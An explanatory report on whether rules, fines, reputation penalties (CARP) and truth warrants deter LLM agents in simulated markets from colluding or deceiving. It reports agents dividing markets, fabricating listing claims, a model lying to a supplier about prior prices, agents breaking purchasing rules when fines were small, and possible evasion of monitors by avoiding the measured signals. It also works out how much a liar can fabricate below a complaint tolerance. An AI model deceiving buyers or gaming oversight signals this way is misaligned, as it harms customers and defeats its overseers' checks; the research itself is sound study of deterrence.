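Dividing the market earns each firm an extra $356 per round at the buyers' expense. In a single round, either firm could gain $200 by breaking the arrangement, so it isn't an equilibrium. Over many rounds, though, a firm may keep to the arrangement for fear that its rival will retaliate.

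In the first condition, the firms had no rules. In the second, their instructions included a written prohibition on coordinating quantities, dividing the market and restricting output. It warned that their decisions might be monitored but set no penalty. The third condition replaced the prohibition with published sanctions.

### Warnings, fines and the way back

The governance graph is a public file that lists each status a firm can have and every permitted move between statuses. One program, the Oracle, checks for four signals: firms changing output in the same direction at once, firms' outputs staying unusually similar, one firm dominating a product, and a firm specialising in one product. A second program, the Controller, applies the sanctions. It can make only the moves listed in the graph, and it records each one in a permanent log. Neither program uses a language model, so a firm can't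 avoid a fine by arguing against it.

| Status | Consequence | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A public notice, with no cost | Expires after a set time |
| Fined | The firm loses 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200 | A clean record, or credits for good behaviour |
| Suspended | The firm produces nothing for a fixed period, such as five rounds | Expires after a set time |

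After two consecutive rounds in which the market looks competitive enough, a firm earns a credit it can use to lower its fine by one level. Without a way to reduce the fine, a firm that was already losing all its profit would have little reason to change. Before every round, each firm reads a notice with its own status and its rival's, the penalties so far, and advice on how to recover.

*Institutional AI* sets its sanctions using the deterrence condition, where the gain is the extra profit from collusion. At the settings above, the lowest fine takes $630 of a colluding firm's $1,800. That should deter a firm that expects to be fined in more than about 56% of rounds. With the highest fine, the threshold falls to about 20%.

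### What happened in 270 runs

Each condition had 90 runs, 15 for each of six model pairings. Each run received a grade from tier 0 (no evidence of collusion) to tier 4 (severe), based on how far the firms specialised and how far one firm dominated each product, compared with normal competition. At the settings above, a competing firm puts about 64% of its output into its cheaper product. The criteria for a severe grade include a firm putting more than about 84% of its output into one product.

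With no rules, 50% of runs were severe. The written prohibition reduced this only to 44%, while the sanctions reduced it to 5.6%. The mean tiers show the same pattern:

| Firms | No rules | Written prohibition | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Both Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Both GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Both Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
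| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini and Grok | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |

Collusion between two GPT-5 Mini firms rose by 0.67 of a tier under the written rule. That rise could be chance, as could much of Grok's fall of 0.80, because each pairing's figure is an average of 15 runs that typically differed by about a tier. It is therefore safer to conclude that the prohibition had no consistent effect than that it backfired. If the rise is real, the prohibition may have caused it by describing a profitable arrangement that the model might not otherwise have considered.

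The threat of sanctions was not enough by itself to prevent collusion. The Controller sanctioned at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines, nearly five per run. If the firms had worked out from the published rules that collusion would be unprofitable, there would have been far fewer fines. Many seem to have adjusted only after a warning or a fine.

### Did the firms stop colluding?

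The sanctions clearly changed the firms' behaviour, but it is less clear that the firms stopped colluding, because the Oracle and the tiers both measure specialisation and concentration. A firm could follow the notices' advice to "diversify across commodities" and get a better tier while still keeping prices high.

Suppose each firm makes 36 units of the product it can make more cheaply and 24 of the other. Total output of each product is 60, so the price is $70, the same as when they divide the market. Each firm earns $1,560, more than it would by competing. Yet both firms are less specialised than competing firms would be, and the run would be graded tier 0. The Oracle might detect outputs that stayed too similar, but here each firm still makes 50% more of its cheaper product than its rival does.

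There is no direct evidence that the firms did this, but the sanctions did set a limit they could learn. To get relief from a fine, the larger seller of a product could have no more than about 77% of that product's sales. The average concentration under sanctions corresponds to a share of about 76%, compared with 89% with no rules and 64% under competition. Runs varied widely, so the match may be a coincidence. Prices would be a better test, but the pooled results cover only concentration, specialisation and profit.

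We also can't tell from profit whether the firms colluded less. Average total profit fell from $79,829 with no rules to $66,815 under sanctions, but fines are deducted from profit, so it would have fallen even if the firms had colluded as much as before.

The tiers may also count some innocent behaviour as collusion. A model that tries specialising early, does well and stops exploring will get a high tier even if it ignores its rival. Economists usually also look for evidence that each firm keeps to the arrangement because the other would punish it for breaking away. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) tests for this directly instead of inferring collusion from market outcomes.

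Even if the improvement was real, the fines may not have caused it. The firms that faced fines also read a new notice with specific advice every round, while those under the prohibition read the same general text each time. The comparison was also slightly unfair because the researchers tried several versions of the sanctions and kept one that reduced severe collusion, but used a single fixed version of the prohibition. They collected the final results in new runs, so luck in choosing that version can't explain the difference, but having tuned only the sanctions still could.

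A few more conditions would separate these explanations:

| Added condition | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Fines without notices | Is losing money enough? |
| The same notices without fines | Are reminders and advice enough? |
| The original prohibition with fines | Does a penalty make the same rule work? |
| Notices and fines at random times | Do firms respond to punishment for collusion, or to any disruption? |
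| Sanctions based on specialisation, with success judged by prices | Do firms stop colluding, or only avoid the signals? |

While choosing its settings, *Institutional AI* did vary how prominently the notices displayed the fines, but it doesn't report the results.

### Newer experiments on words and money

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) later tested versions of the first two conditions in a different market, where two copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for 300 rounds. Garra warned one group that a regulator was monitoring the market and might impose penalties, but no penalty ever came. For another group, Garra deducted money from profits when prices stayed high but didn't tell the models why they had earned less. In the index below, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the price a monopolist would charge.

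| Condition | Price index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning only | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Hidden deduction only | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |

So a deduction can work on its own, and a warning alone can also have a considerable effect. Because Garra measured prices, the models couldn't improve their scores just by rearranging who sold what. But the study used only one model and seven runs per condition, so the difference between the effects of the warning and the deduction may be due to chance, and no group got both. The models' basic instructions mattered at least as much as either intervention. When the instructions included a note that lower prices usually sell more, the index was −0.17 without any regulation.

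Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, compared the same penalty with and without an explanation. Pairs of agents checked computer code and then decided whether to accept each other's work. The rule said to accept only after seeing the partner's complete log, but the logs were too long to send, so the only way to obey was to reject everything. Agents earned 10 points for each correct verdict, and most of the work was sound, so breaking the rule usually paid. Cahyono waited until both agents in a pair had accepted unverified work twice, then began deducting 10 points for each violation. The table gives the share of later rounds in which both agents broke the rule:

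| Model | No penalty | Unexplained penalty | Penalty with a message naming the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 83% | 66% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 98% | 86% |

The penalty cancelled the gain from a correct acceptance, and rejecting never scored worse than accepting, so agents aiming only to maximize their score no longer had a reason to break the rule. Most agents kept breaking it anyway. Four rounds may have been too few for them to detect the change, and a clear explanation of it helped GPT-6-Luna. But no group got the explanation without the penalty, so the experiment can't show whether the explanation alone would have been enough.

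None of the experiments covered here has run the full set of conditions. No result separates the effect of a rule from the effect of a fine in the market that *Institutional AI* studied. Garra's and Cahyono's results suggest that whether agents obey a rule with no penalty depends on the model.

### When a written rule is enough

Agents often obey a rule that carries no penalty if they have nothing to gain by breaking it. In Cahyono's experiment, 15 pairs of each model played ten rounds with no reward, and no pair colluded. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) asked agents to check the free disk space on a server that displayed a notice telling AI agents to keep out. Some agents running Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, stopped even though their instructions said the owner had authorised the check.

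Agents that have learned to break a rule for a reward may keep breaking it after the reward is gone. When Cahyono told colluding pairs of agents that the rewards had stopped, they still colluded in 56% to 100% of rounds, depending on the model. Erasing both agents' memories ended the collusion. A platform would therefore do better to remove the reward for lying before its selling agents have a long record of profitable lies.

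Results conflict when breaking the rule does pay. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), agents based on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 tended to collude on prices even when instructed not to. But in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a simple instruction to avoid collusion drove prices below the competitive level and almost down to cost, so the agents gave up profits they could have earned by competing normally. Written rules can therefore bind AI agents, but their effect varies so much with the model, the wording and the market that a designer can't count on a rule without testing it on the agents it will govern.

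A designer can sometimes change the situation instead of adding a rule or a fine. When Garra added a third seller that set prices at random near the old competitive level, the other two cut their prices below the new competitive level. Cahyono lifted the limit on message length so that agents could obey the rule and still approve good work. Agents that had been colluding then rejected nearly all the faulty work he planted. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) gave LLM traders the same goods and payoffs under five trading procedures, and they achieved from 56% to 89% of the possible gains from trade, depending on the procedure.

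### From collusion to lying

The experiment in *Institutional AI* is relevant because collusion, like deception, is a profitable violation that a written rule might fail to stop. But the firms made no claims to each other or to their buyers, so no firm's statements gave anyone a false belief. Fines probably stop collusion more easily than they stop deception.

For one thing, collusion requires a partner, and a firm that breaks the arrangement gains $200 straight away. A fine for colluding therefore adds to a short-run incentive the firm already has. A phone seller who writes "like new" needs no partner, and nothing in the sale itself rewards her for stopping.

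Detection is also much easier because the Oracle has access to the exact quantity each firm produces in every round and can apply its thresholds without requesting information from anyone. By contrast, if El and Zou's watch case had gone on sale, a program with access to the product description could have flagged "silicone" as unsupported but couldn't have determined what the case was made of.

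## Can a platform penalise lies it cannot verify?

A platform may not know what El and Zou's watch case is made of, but a buyer who expected soft silicone and received hard plastic can complain. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a penalty that uses only such complaints and tested it on LLM agents that write product listings.

Complaints are imperfect evidence. Suppose a seller has 100 buyers and misleads 20 of them. If 30% of the misled buyers complain and 5% of the others complain by mistake, the platform receives ten complaints and can't tell which six are justified. Yang and colleagues also assume that buyers check claims less closely when they trust the seller, so a seller with a good reputation draws fewer complaints per lie.

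### Asking sellers to be honest

Telling the models not to lie would be simpler. To test whether this works, Yang and colleagues took products from real brand catalogues, showed each model its rivals' listings and let it add claims to its own. The fabrication rate is the share of added claims that the product's full record doesn't support.

They tried six honesty instructions: a plain rule, a polite request, a strict ban, an ethical appeal, a checklist, and a warning about the consequences of lying. They also put the models under one of two kinds of competitive pressure. The ranges below cover four models, and those in the last column also cover all six wordings.

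| What the model read about competition | Fabrication with no honesty instruction | Fabrication with one |
|---|---|---|
| Its only objective is to beat rivals on attractiveness | 82–99% | 43–93% |
| It loses the sale if it omits a feature that a top rival lists | 65–88% | 52–83% |

Warning the model that false claims lead to complaints, a lower reputation and a penalty helped most. Under the first kind of pressure, fabrication fell to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, but stayed at 81% for Gemma-3-27B and 72% for Llama-3.3-70B.

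These figures probably overstate how readily the models ignore a request for honesty, because the competitive instructions contradicted that request. A model can't treat beating its rivals as its *only* objective and also put honesty first. The second version even included an instruction to ignore generic disclaimers. However, real owners could write similar instructions, and the platform wouldn't see them.

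All four models date from 2024 or 2025, but newer ones also deceive. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), where models run a simulated vending-machine business, all three models in the title lied to suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 once took the prices its previous distributor had charged, lowered them by about 21%, and presented them to a new supplier as the real prices. GPT-6 Astra, which never lied, made more money than any of the three.

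### Building the penalty

In Yang and colleagues' simulated market, each seller has a reputation *r* between 0 and 1, which the seller sees as a rating out of five stars. Buyers favour sellers with better reputations. After every round, the reputation recovers part of the way towards 1, and the platform subtracts a penalty.

The simplest penalty is *cD*, where *D* is the share of buyers who complain and *c* sets the strength. But this also punishes honest sellers, because some of their buyers complain by mistake. Suppose 5% do, *c* is 1, and each round a reputation recovers a quarter of its distance to 1. An honest seller's reputation settles at 0.8, or four stars out of five, where the loss equals the recovery. If the platform triples *c* to deter liars, the honest seller drops to two stars.

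To avoid this, the platform can ignore complaints up to a tolerance τ and penalise only the excess, *D* − τ. Yang and colleagues set τ at one and a half times the rate of mistaken complaints, which is 7.5% if that rate is 5%. An honest seller with a typical number of complaints is then not penalised.

The penalty also has to be larger for trusted sellers, whose lies draw fewer complaints. Suppose misled buyers complain 46% of the time about a seller with no reputation and 10% of the time about one with a perfect reputation. By the deterrence condition, the trusted seller's penalty must be 4.6 times as large to deter equally well. Multiplying the penalty by 1 + λ*r*, with λ = 3.6, achieves this at both ends of the scale and roughly in between. The full penalty is

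*c*(1 + λ*r*) max(0, *D* − τ).

Yang and colleagues call this penalty CARP (Complaint-driven Adaptive Reputation Penalty). When *c* = 1 and a tenth of buyers complain, a seller with a reputation of 0.2 loses about a fifth of a star, while a seller with a perfect reputation loses more than half a star.

A platform can apply this formula without knowing whether any particular claim is true, but it must estimate τ and λ. Yang and colleagues' λ of about 3.6 comes from an assumption about how quickly complaints fall as trust rises. A real platform would have to measure this, perhaps by inspecting a random sample of sales.

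To set the tolerance τ, Yang and colleagues suggest estimating the rate of mistaken complaints from the sellers who receive the fewest complaints. This works if nearly honest sellers are the largest group in the market. But if most sellers use models that fabricate as often as the ones in the experiment, even the sellers with the fewest complaints may be lying, and the tolerance will be too high. To address this, they propose basing the estimate on a smaller group of the best sellers, which helps only if some sellers are honest.

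### What honest sellers lose

The tolerance did protect honest sellers in the simulations:

| Penalty | Share of sales that honest sellers kept |
|---|---|
| CARP | 100% |
| Three standard reputation methods, including the Beta formula | 96% |
| Flat penalty, with *c* = 3 | 91% |
| CARP without the tolerance | 89% |

CARP also had the best overall score with all four models. The score counts both the buyers who would have chosen differently with accurate information and the sales that honest sellers lose. Part of the benefit comes from low-rated sellers reaching fewer buyers, so they do less harm even if they keep lying.

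However, honest sellers are safe only on average, and a small seller can exceed the 7.5% tolerance by bad luck. If each buyer has a 5% chance of complaining by mistake, a seller with 20 sales exceeds it about a quarter of the time, because two complaints are enough. A seller with 100 sales exceeds it about one time in eight, and one with 1,000 sales almost never does. For the woman selling a single phone, one complaint means a complaint rate of 100%. The platform could wait until a seller has made enough sales before applying the penalty, but she would have left the platform by then.

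Competitors could also abuse the scheme. An honest seller with 100 sales can expect about five mistaken complaints, so a rival who files three fake ones pushes her over the limit. Yang and colleagues' simulation includes mistaken complaints but no malicious ones.

The buyers are also artificial, and in the main simulation they follow a fixed rule that favours listings with more desirable features. When language models acted as buyers instead, they chose a listing with invented features over an honest listing for the same product at least 80% of the time. But they had been instructed to judge value from the listed features and the price, which gave them little reason to be suspicious. People might doubt such listings more, or might not bother to complain.

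### How much can a careful liar hide?

The tolerance also gives liars some room. Let *f* be the share of a seller's claims that are false, and suppose it misleads the same share of buyers. If *p*_det is the chance that a misled buyer complains and *p*_false is the chance that any other buyer does, the expected complaint rate is

*p*_false + *f*(*p*_det − *p*_false).

The seller pays no penalty while this is at most τ, which equals *p*_false × (1 + margin). The most it can fabricate for free is therefore

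*f* = margin × *p*_false / (*p*_det − *p*_false).

With a margin of 0.5, mistaken complaints at 0.05 and detection at 0.3, this is 0.025/0.25, or 0.10. A tenth of the seller's claims can be false. Yang and colleagues put the harm to buyers in this case slightly lower, at 0.088, presumably because not every false claim changes what somebody buys. The room for lying grows quickly as fewer misled buyers complain:

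| Chance that a misled buyer complains | Share of claims that can be false without penalty |
|---|---|
| 30% | 10% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 7.5% or less | 100% |

At 7.5% the scheme collapses, because even a seller that misleads every buyer stays within the tolerance.

The formula treats *p*_det as fixed, but the case for harsher penalties on trusted sellers assumes that it falls as reputation rises. If buyers complain about 30% of a new seller's lies and the rate falls by a factor of 4.6, they complain about only 6.5% of a fully trusted seller's lies. That seller could then lie in every claim, and the larger multiplier would have no effect because it would be multiplying zero.

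Some lies are even harder for buyers to discover. Yang and colleagues give "organic" and "clinically tested" as examples of claims models invent, but a buyer who uses a face cream for a year still won't know whether anyone tested it. Peer prediction can't help either, because reviewers who can't detect the lie have nothing useful to report. CARP lets a platform penalise lies it can't verify, as long as enough victims notice them.

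A language model may not find the limit by itself. When Yang and colleagues told models about the tolerance and asked them to stay just below it, the models fabricated 47% to 77% of their claims and lost their reputations. Lying this much lost them sales, but it also did more harm than careful cheating would have. Under CARP, the models still misled 24% to 35% of buyers, compared with about 2% for a perfectly calculating liar in the same market.

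### A penalty that sellers ignored

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the penalty made sellers write more honest listings. They paired it with SPARC (Self-Penalty-Aware Reflective Correction), a short note that the seller receives only after its reputation falls. They compared four conditions to separate the effect of losing reputation from that of reading a note. These included a neutral note that asked the seller to review its organisation and wording, and arrived in the same rounds as the SPARC note.

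| Does lying lower reputation? | Note | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | Starting point for comparison |
| No | Neutral | Within 4 percentage points of the starting point |
| Yes | Neutral | Almost the same as with the neutral note and no penalty |
| Yes | SPARC | 57 and 62 points lower for the open models, 17 and 34 points lower for the closed ones |

The penalty alone barely changed what the models wrote. They lost reputation and sales but kept fabricating. Fabrication fell only when the SPARC note followed the loss.

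The figures in the last row come from a version that keeps reminding the seller after its reputation has recovered. Without the reminder, sellers became more honest when their reputations fell, but started lying again once their reputations recovered.

Yang and colleagues attribute the result to self-interest. The note never mentions honesty or false claims, and sellers that could lie without penalty kept lying. In 62% to 80% of the explanations of their decisions under the penalty with SPARC, the models blamed a fall in reputation or sales on a claim they had added. Few explanations cited a rule about honesty.

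But besides inviting reflection, the note tells the seller that its last change caused the fall, and ends with "Reverse that specific change this round." A seller could obey by restoring its original listing, without caring about sales or working out which claims were false. The seller's explanation might also just repeat the note. Yang and colleagues could have tested this by sending the same note to sellers whose reputations were safe, but those sellers never received it, so the experiment can't distinguish self-interest from obedience.

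Another result is consistent with this. In every round, some models read an explanation that false claims lead to complaints, lower reputation and fewer buyers. They often gave the same kind of reasoning as the SPARC sellers, yet about half their added claims were false, compared with 6% to 31% under SPARC. Yang and colleagues conclude that models respond more to consequences they have experienced than to ones they have only read about. The difference could also come from the instruction to reverse the change, which the explanation didn't include.

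A platform can't count on sellers using SPARC. It could put the note in its own messages to sellers, but an owner who profits from false listings could filter them out. Every seller in the penalty comparison above received SPARC, so CARP's overall score depends partly on a note that real sellers might never read.

### Do AI agents respond to incentives?

The deterrence condition predicts behaviour only if agents notice what pays and act on it, and these sellers didn't do so without help.

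They may not have understood the penalty. They were told that sales depended on reputation and that leaving out a rival's attractive feature would lose buyers, but not that false claims would lower their reputation. They had only six rounds to work this out. Garra's pricing agents, which had 300 rounds, did respond to deductions that nobody had explained.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that competent AI agents respond to incentives such as liability, punishment and damage to their reputations, provided that the consequences affect the agent's goals and the agent learns about them. On this view, the penalty failed because the sellers hadn't learned how it worked. It is harder to explain why the models that read an explanation, and could describe the incentive, still fabricated half the claims they added.

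Stating a penalty can make an agent less likely to obey a rule. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested 12 models as purchasing assistants for a company. A regulation required them to buy from certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and an uncertified one charged $2,800. Gemini 3 Flash obeyed the rule every time when no fine was mentioned, but only 34% of the time when told that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, it again obeyed every time.

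Deterrence theory explains the last two results, because the small fine was worth risking to save $2,400 and the large one wasn't. It can't explain the first result, since a rule with no fine should be the easiest to break. The model seems to have weighed the gain from breaking the rule against the penalty only once it was given numbers, so a weak penalty can be worse than none, as with the day-care fine.

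GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash, by contrast, obeyed the rule every time, both with no fine and with the small one. When the regulation was less strongly worded and enforcement was weak, Grok 4.1 Fast obeyed 8% of the time, but 92% of the time when told that another company had paid a fine. Okamoto and colleagues conclude that no single theory of why people obey rules fits all the models. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, so the large changes are more reliable than the exact percentages.

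Some agents don't change even after repeated punishment. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) studied a simulated town of Grok agents that could report one another's crimes. In one study, sanctioned agents typically committed another crime within about an hour of simulated time. But one agent, whose instructions encouraged it to cause conflict, received 54 of the 57 sanctions, so this is mostly evidence about that agent. Some of the others committed fewer crimes when proof became more certain.

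A platform should prefer penalties that protect buyers even if the seller keeps lying. A lower search ranking does this because it sends buyers to other sellers, while a fine leaves buyers exposed if the seller pays it and continues to lie.

### When buyers can't judge what they need

Sending buyers elsewhere works only if they pay attention to reputation and have a better seller to switch to. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated markets for credence goods, such as medical treatment and repairs, where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. Every buyer and seller was a copy of GPT-5.1.

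In a phone repair example, a customer's phone is equally likely to have a small fault or a big one, and only the repairer can tell which. A thorough repair costs the repairer $6 and fixes either fault. A quick repair costs $2 and fixes only the small one. A working phone is worth $10 to the customer, who must pay even if the repair fails. A dishonest repairer can do a quick repair on a big fault, do an unnecessary thorough repair, or charge for a thorough repair after doing a quick one.

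In theory, prices can keep a repairer honest if customers can see which repair they received. If a quick repair costs the customer $3 and a thorough one $7, and the repairer makes $1 profit on either, the repairer has no reason to choose the wrong one. Customers should therefore look for repairers who make the same profit on both repairs.

GPT-5.1's customers looked for low prices instead. In one-off dealings, every customer bought from sellers with no stated goal, who charged on average about $4 for the quick repair and $7 for the other. Those prices made the quick repair more profitable. Sellers told to maximise their own payoff charged about $5 and $9, a profit of $3 on either repair, and got no customers. The customers were probably right to avoid these sellers, who mostly intended to cheat even though cheating earned them nothing extra.

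When the same agents dealt with each other for 16 rounds, prices fell and most customers bought, but the cheating continued. The table shows how often sellers did a quick repair on a big fault. Erlei and Meub took the figures for people from an earlier experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter.

| What customers could see | People | GPT-5.1, no stated goal | GPT-5.1, maximise own payoff | GPT-5.1, care only about fairness |
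|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the repair nor who did it | 73% | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Who did it | 64% | 87% | 100% | 5% |
| Which repair they got | 53% | 100% | 97% | 0% |
| Both | 36% | 99% | 100% | 2% |

Among people, seeing both pieces of information halved this kind of cheating. The same information made almost no difference to GPT-5.1 sellers without a fairness goal, because the customers didn't use it to punish them. Customers who could recognise payoff-maximising sellers, but couldn't see which repair they got, earned $55 between them over the 16 rounds, less than the $102 they would have earned by staying out of the market. Reputation helped customers of sellers with no stated goal, so its effect is hard to predict. These results come from one model, and human customers might have punished the same sellers.

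In Yang and colleagues' experiment, telling sellers to care only about fairness worked far better than the honesty instructions. One likely reason is that it replaced the seller's goal, while the honesty instructions competed with an order to win. But the seller's owner chooses the goal, and fair sellers earned less than sellers with no stated goal when customers couldn't see which repair they got. When customers could see the repair, fair sellers earned more. If customers could also recognise sellers, the fair ones earned $1.15 per round and those with no stated goal earned $0.87. Each market contained only one kind of seller, so this doesn't show that a fair seller would outcompete a dishonest one.

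A seller might compete better if customers could see its instructions. Erlei and Meub cite *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025), in which human experts who cared about others could outcompete selfish ones by delegating their decisions to an AI agent with a published goal. A platform would have to make sure the agent really had the published goal.

Making sellers liable for the result was more reliable. When the rules forced sellers to fix the fault, every customer bought, even in one-off dealings, and the remaining dishonesty was mostly overcharging. The platform would still need to check whether the phone worked afterwards, but that is easier than checking whether the repairer described the fault honestly.

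A seller can also escape CARP, like other reputation penalties, by returning under a new name. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) simulated a used-car market in which one dishonest seller ran several accounts. Whenever an account's reputation fell below 0.3, the seller closed it and opened another with a reputation of 0.8. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect reputations while the dishonest accounts averaged 0.4 to 0.5, but buyers using Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT 5.4 didn't consistently act on the difference. When half of the 12 accounts were dishonest, telling Gemini buyers to check prices and reputations more carefully cut the dishonest seller's share of revenue by about 30%.

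## Does staking money on a claim deter false claims?

Van Alstyne (2023) worked out much of the theory of truth warrants, in which a seller backs a particular claim with money held in escrow by a third party, such as the platform. If a buyer proves the claim false, the buyer takes the money. Otherwise, the seller gets it back. A seller can escape bad ratings by opening a new account, but that doesn't release the money in escrow.

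Staking money on a claim is a practice older than online markets. In the nineteenth century, the company selling the Carbolic Smoke Ball advertised that it would pay £100 to anyone who used the product and still caught influenza, and it deposited £1,000 in a bank to back the promise. According to the University of Virginia School of Law, law professor Yonathan Arbel calls this the first truth bounty.

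Suppose the phone seller writes "like new" and stakes $100 on it. If the phone is as good as she says, she only has to wait to get her money back. If the battery is worn and half of all cheated buyers would prove it, the warrant costs her $50 on average, more than the $40 she gains by lying. Only an honest seller can therefore expect to offer the warrant without losing money, so the offer is evidence that the phone is as described, even before the buyer checks it.

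Economists call staking money on a claim a costly signal. In *Truth warrants*, a Boston University dissertation, Nichols (2025) traces the idea to Michael Spence, who argued in 1973 that workers can prove their ability by getting an education that less able workers would find too costly. A warrant, or money staked on a claim, is a cheaper signal than a degree because an honest person gets her stake back.

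A $100 fine would deter the seller as well as a $100 warrant if the platform could collect it. With a warrant, the seller deposits the money in advance, and buyers can treat a refusal to stake any as a reason to doubt the seller's claim.

### When does a warranted lie stop paying?

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated market called TruthMarketTwin. A high-quality item costs the seller $4 to make, sells for $8 and is worth $12 to the buyer. A low-quality item costs $2, sells for $3 and is worth $4. The platform fixes the prices, and buyers learn the true quality only after paying. A seller can stake $8 to warrant a claim of high quality, and a buyer can pay $1 to challenge it.

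| What the seller does | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sells high quality as high | $4 | $4 |
| Sells low quality as low | $1 | $1 |
| Sells low quality as high, with no warrant | $6 | −$4 |
| Sells low quality as high with a warrant, and the buyer challenges | −$2 | $3 |

If buyers challenge a share *p* of warranted lies, a lie earns 6 − 8*p* dollars on average. An honest high-quality sale earns $4, so once *p* exceeds a quarter, a seller who can make either quality earns more by making high-quality goods and describing them honestly. A seller who has only low-quality goods, such as the owner of a worn phone, earns $1 by being honest, so buyers have to challenge more than five-eighths of warranted lies to deter her.

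These thresholds compare single items, but low-quality items also cost less to make, so a seller can produce more of them. Each seller in the simulation can spend $18 a round on production. If she makes nine low-quality items and warrants them all as high quality, her profit is 54 − 72*p* dollars, where *p* is the fraction of false warranties that buyers challenge. If she describes her items honestly, her most profitable mix is four high-quality items and one low-quality one, for a profit of $17. On this comparison, honesty is more profitable only when buyers challenge just over half of the lies.

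A cheated buyer gains $7 by challenging. If every cheated buyer does so, a seller loses $2 on each warranted lie. But this assumes that the judge is always right. If the judge upheld more than one in eight challenges to true claims, buyers could profit by challenging every claim, because an eighth of the $8 stake covers the $1 fee. Honest sellers would then lose, on average, more than $1 of their $4 profit on each item.

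### Why buyers must also distrust claims without a warrant

Warrants are voluntary, so a liar can omit one. If buyers believe her anyway, she earns the full $6, and the warrant system hasn't deterred her.

Lei and colleagues show that the market has an equilibrium in which buyers refuse any item claimed to be high quality without a warrant. A liar without a warrant then sells nothing and loses her production costs, while a liar with one loses $2. Honest sellers of high-quality goods must offer warrants to find buyers, but this costs them nothing as long as they get their stakes back. Low-quality items need no warrant, because a buyer who pays the low price benefits whichever quality he receives.

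Without warrants, buyers who expected sellers to lie would reject all claims of high quality. Sellers would then make only low-quality goods, and each sale would create $2 of value for buyer and seller combined instead of $8. The economist George Akerlof described this kind of collapse in a 1970 paper on "the market for lemons", or bad used cars.

### Staking money on the news

Nichols tested warrants on people who were paid to share interesting headlines, true or false. In his first experiment, 1,490 social-media users each saw 20 headlines, half of them true. They started with 50 cents, gained 5 cents for each interesting headline they shared and lost 5 cents for each boring one. Some could also mark a headline as true at no cost. Others could warrant it, which earned them 10 cents if it was true and cost them 10 cents if it was false. A later experiment with 1,784 people added a group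 that was not paid for sharing. The table gives the number of true headlines people shared for each false one.

| Condition | First experiment | Later experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No payments | not tested | 1.31 |
| Payments for interesting headlines | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| The same payments, plus free marking | 1.00 | not tested |
| The same payments, plus warrants | 1.64 | 1.48 |

In the first experiment, free marking raised the sharing of true headlines by 10 percentage points but had no clear effect on false ones. Warrants raised the sharing of true headlines by 24 points and lowered the sharing of false ones by 8.

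Warrants also seem to have reduced the sharing of false headlines that nobody warranted. People could still earn 5 cents by sharing a false but interesting headline without a warrant. On average, people who could mark headlines for free did this with 1.95 of the five such headlines they saw, compared with 1.40 for people who could use warrants. Some of the difference may be false headlines that people warranted by mistake, but total sharing of false headlines also fell.

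Nichols's warrants were more attractive than real ones, because his participants earned a bonus for warranting the truth, while someone who makes a real warrant only gets the stake back. The bonus could explain much of the increase in true headlines. He also penalised every false warrant automatically, so *p* was 1. In the later experiment, paying for interesting headlines raised the sharing of false ones by 27 points compared with no payments, and warrants only reduced that rise to 16 points.

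A warrant can make a false claim more convincing to readers, at least until somebody challenges it. In another experiment, Nichols asked 2,003 people to rate the accuracy of headlines from 1 to 7. Seeing that somebody had staked money on a headline raised its rating by 0.36 if it was true and by 0.29 if it was false. People who had already used warrants seemed harder to fool. In the later experiment, where everyone shared headlines before rating any, warrants raised the ratings of true headlines by 0.29 and had no clear effect on false ones.

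### Human buyers and automated sellers

*Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), a working paper, tested the idea in a market. Its 250 participants played up to seven rounds as buyers, each facing seven automated sellers. Half saw only the sellers' ratings, and the other half also saw warrants. The sellers followed scripts, such as always cheating or being honest until the last round.

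Buyers preferred items with warrants. Each seller offered one item per round, and a warrant raised sales by about 0.31 items. Sellers also made their first sale more than three rounds earlier with a warranted item. The working paper describes the effect on sales as nearly twice that of reputation, but this compares having a warrant with a one-unit change in ratings, so the ratio depends on the rating scale.

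Buyers were nevertheless worse off in the market with warrants. A good item was worth 14 to them and cost 10 without a warrant or 12 with one, so the warrant halved their gain from an honest sale. They also had no extra money to cover the higher price, and total sales fell by 11.4%. Some buyers lost more by challenging true claims in the hope of winning the stake. The share of false claims fell, but the working paper hadn't yet tested that drop statistically. Since the sellers followed scripts, the drop is also weak evidence that a seller free to choose would become more honest.

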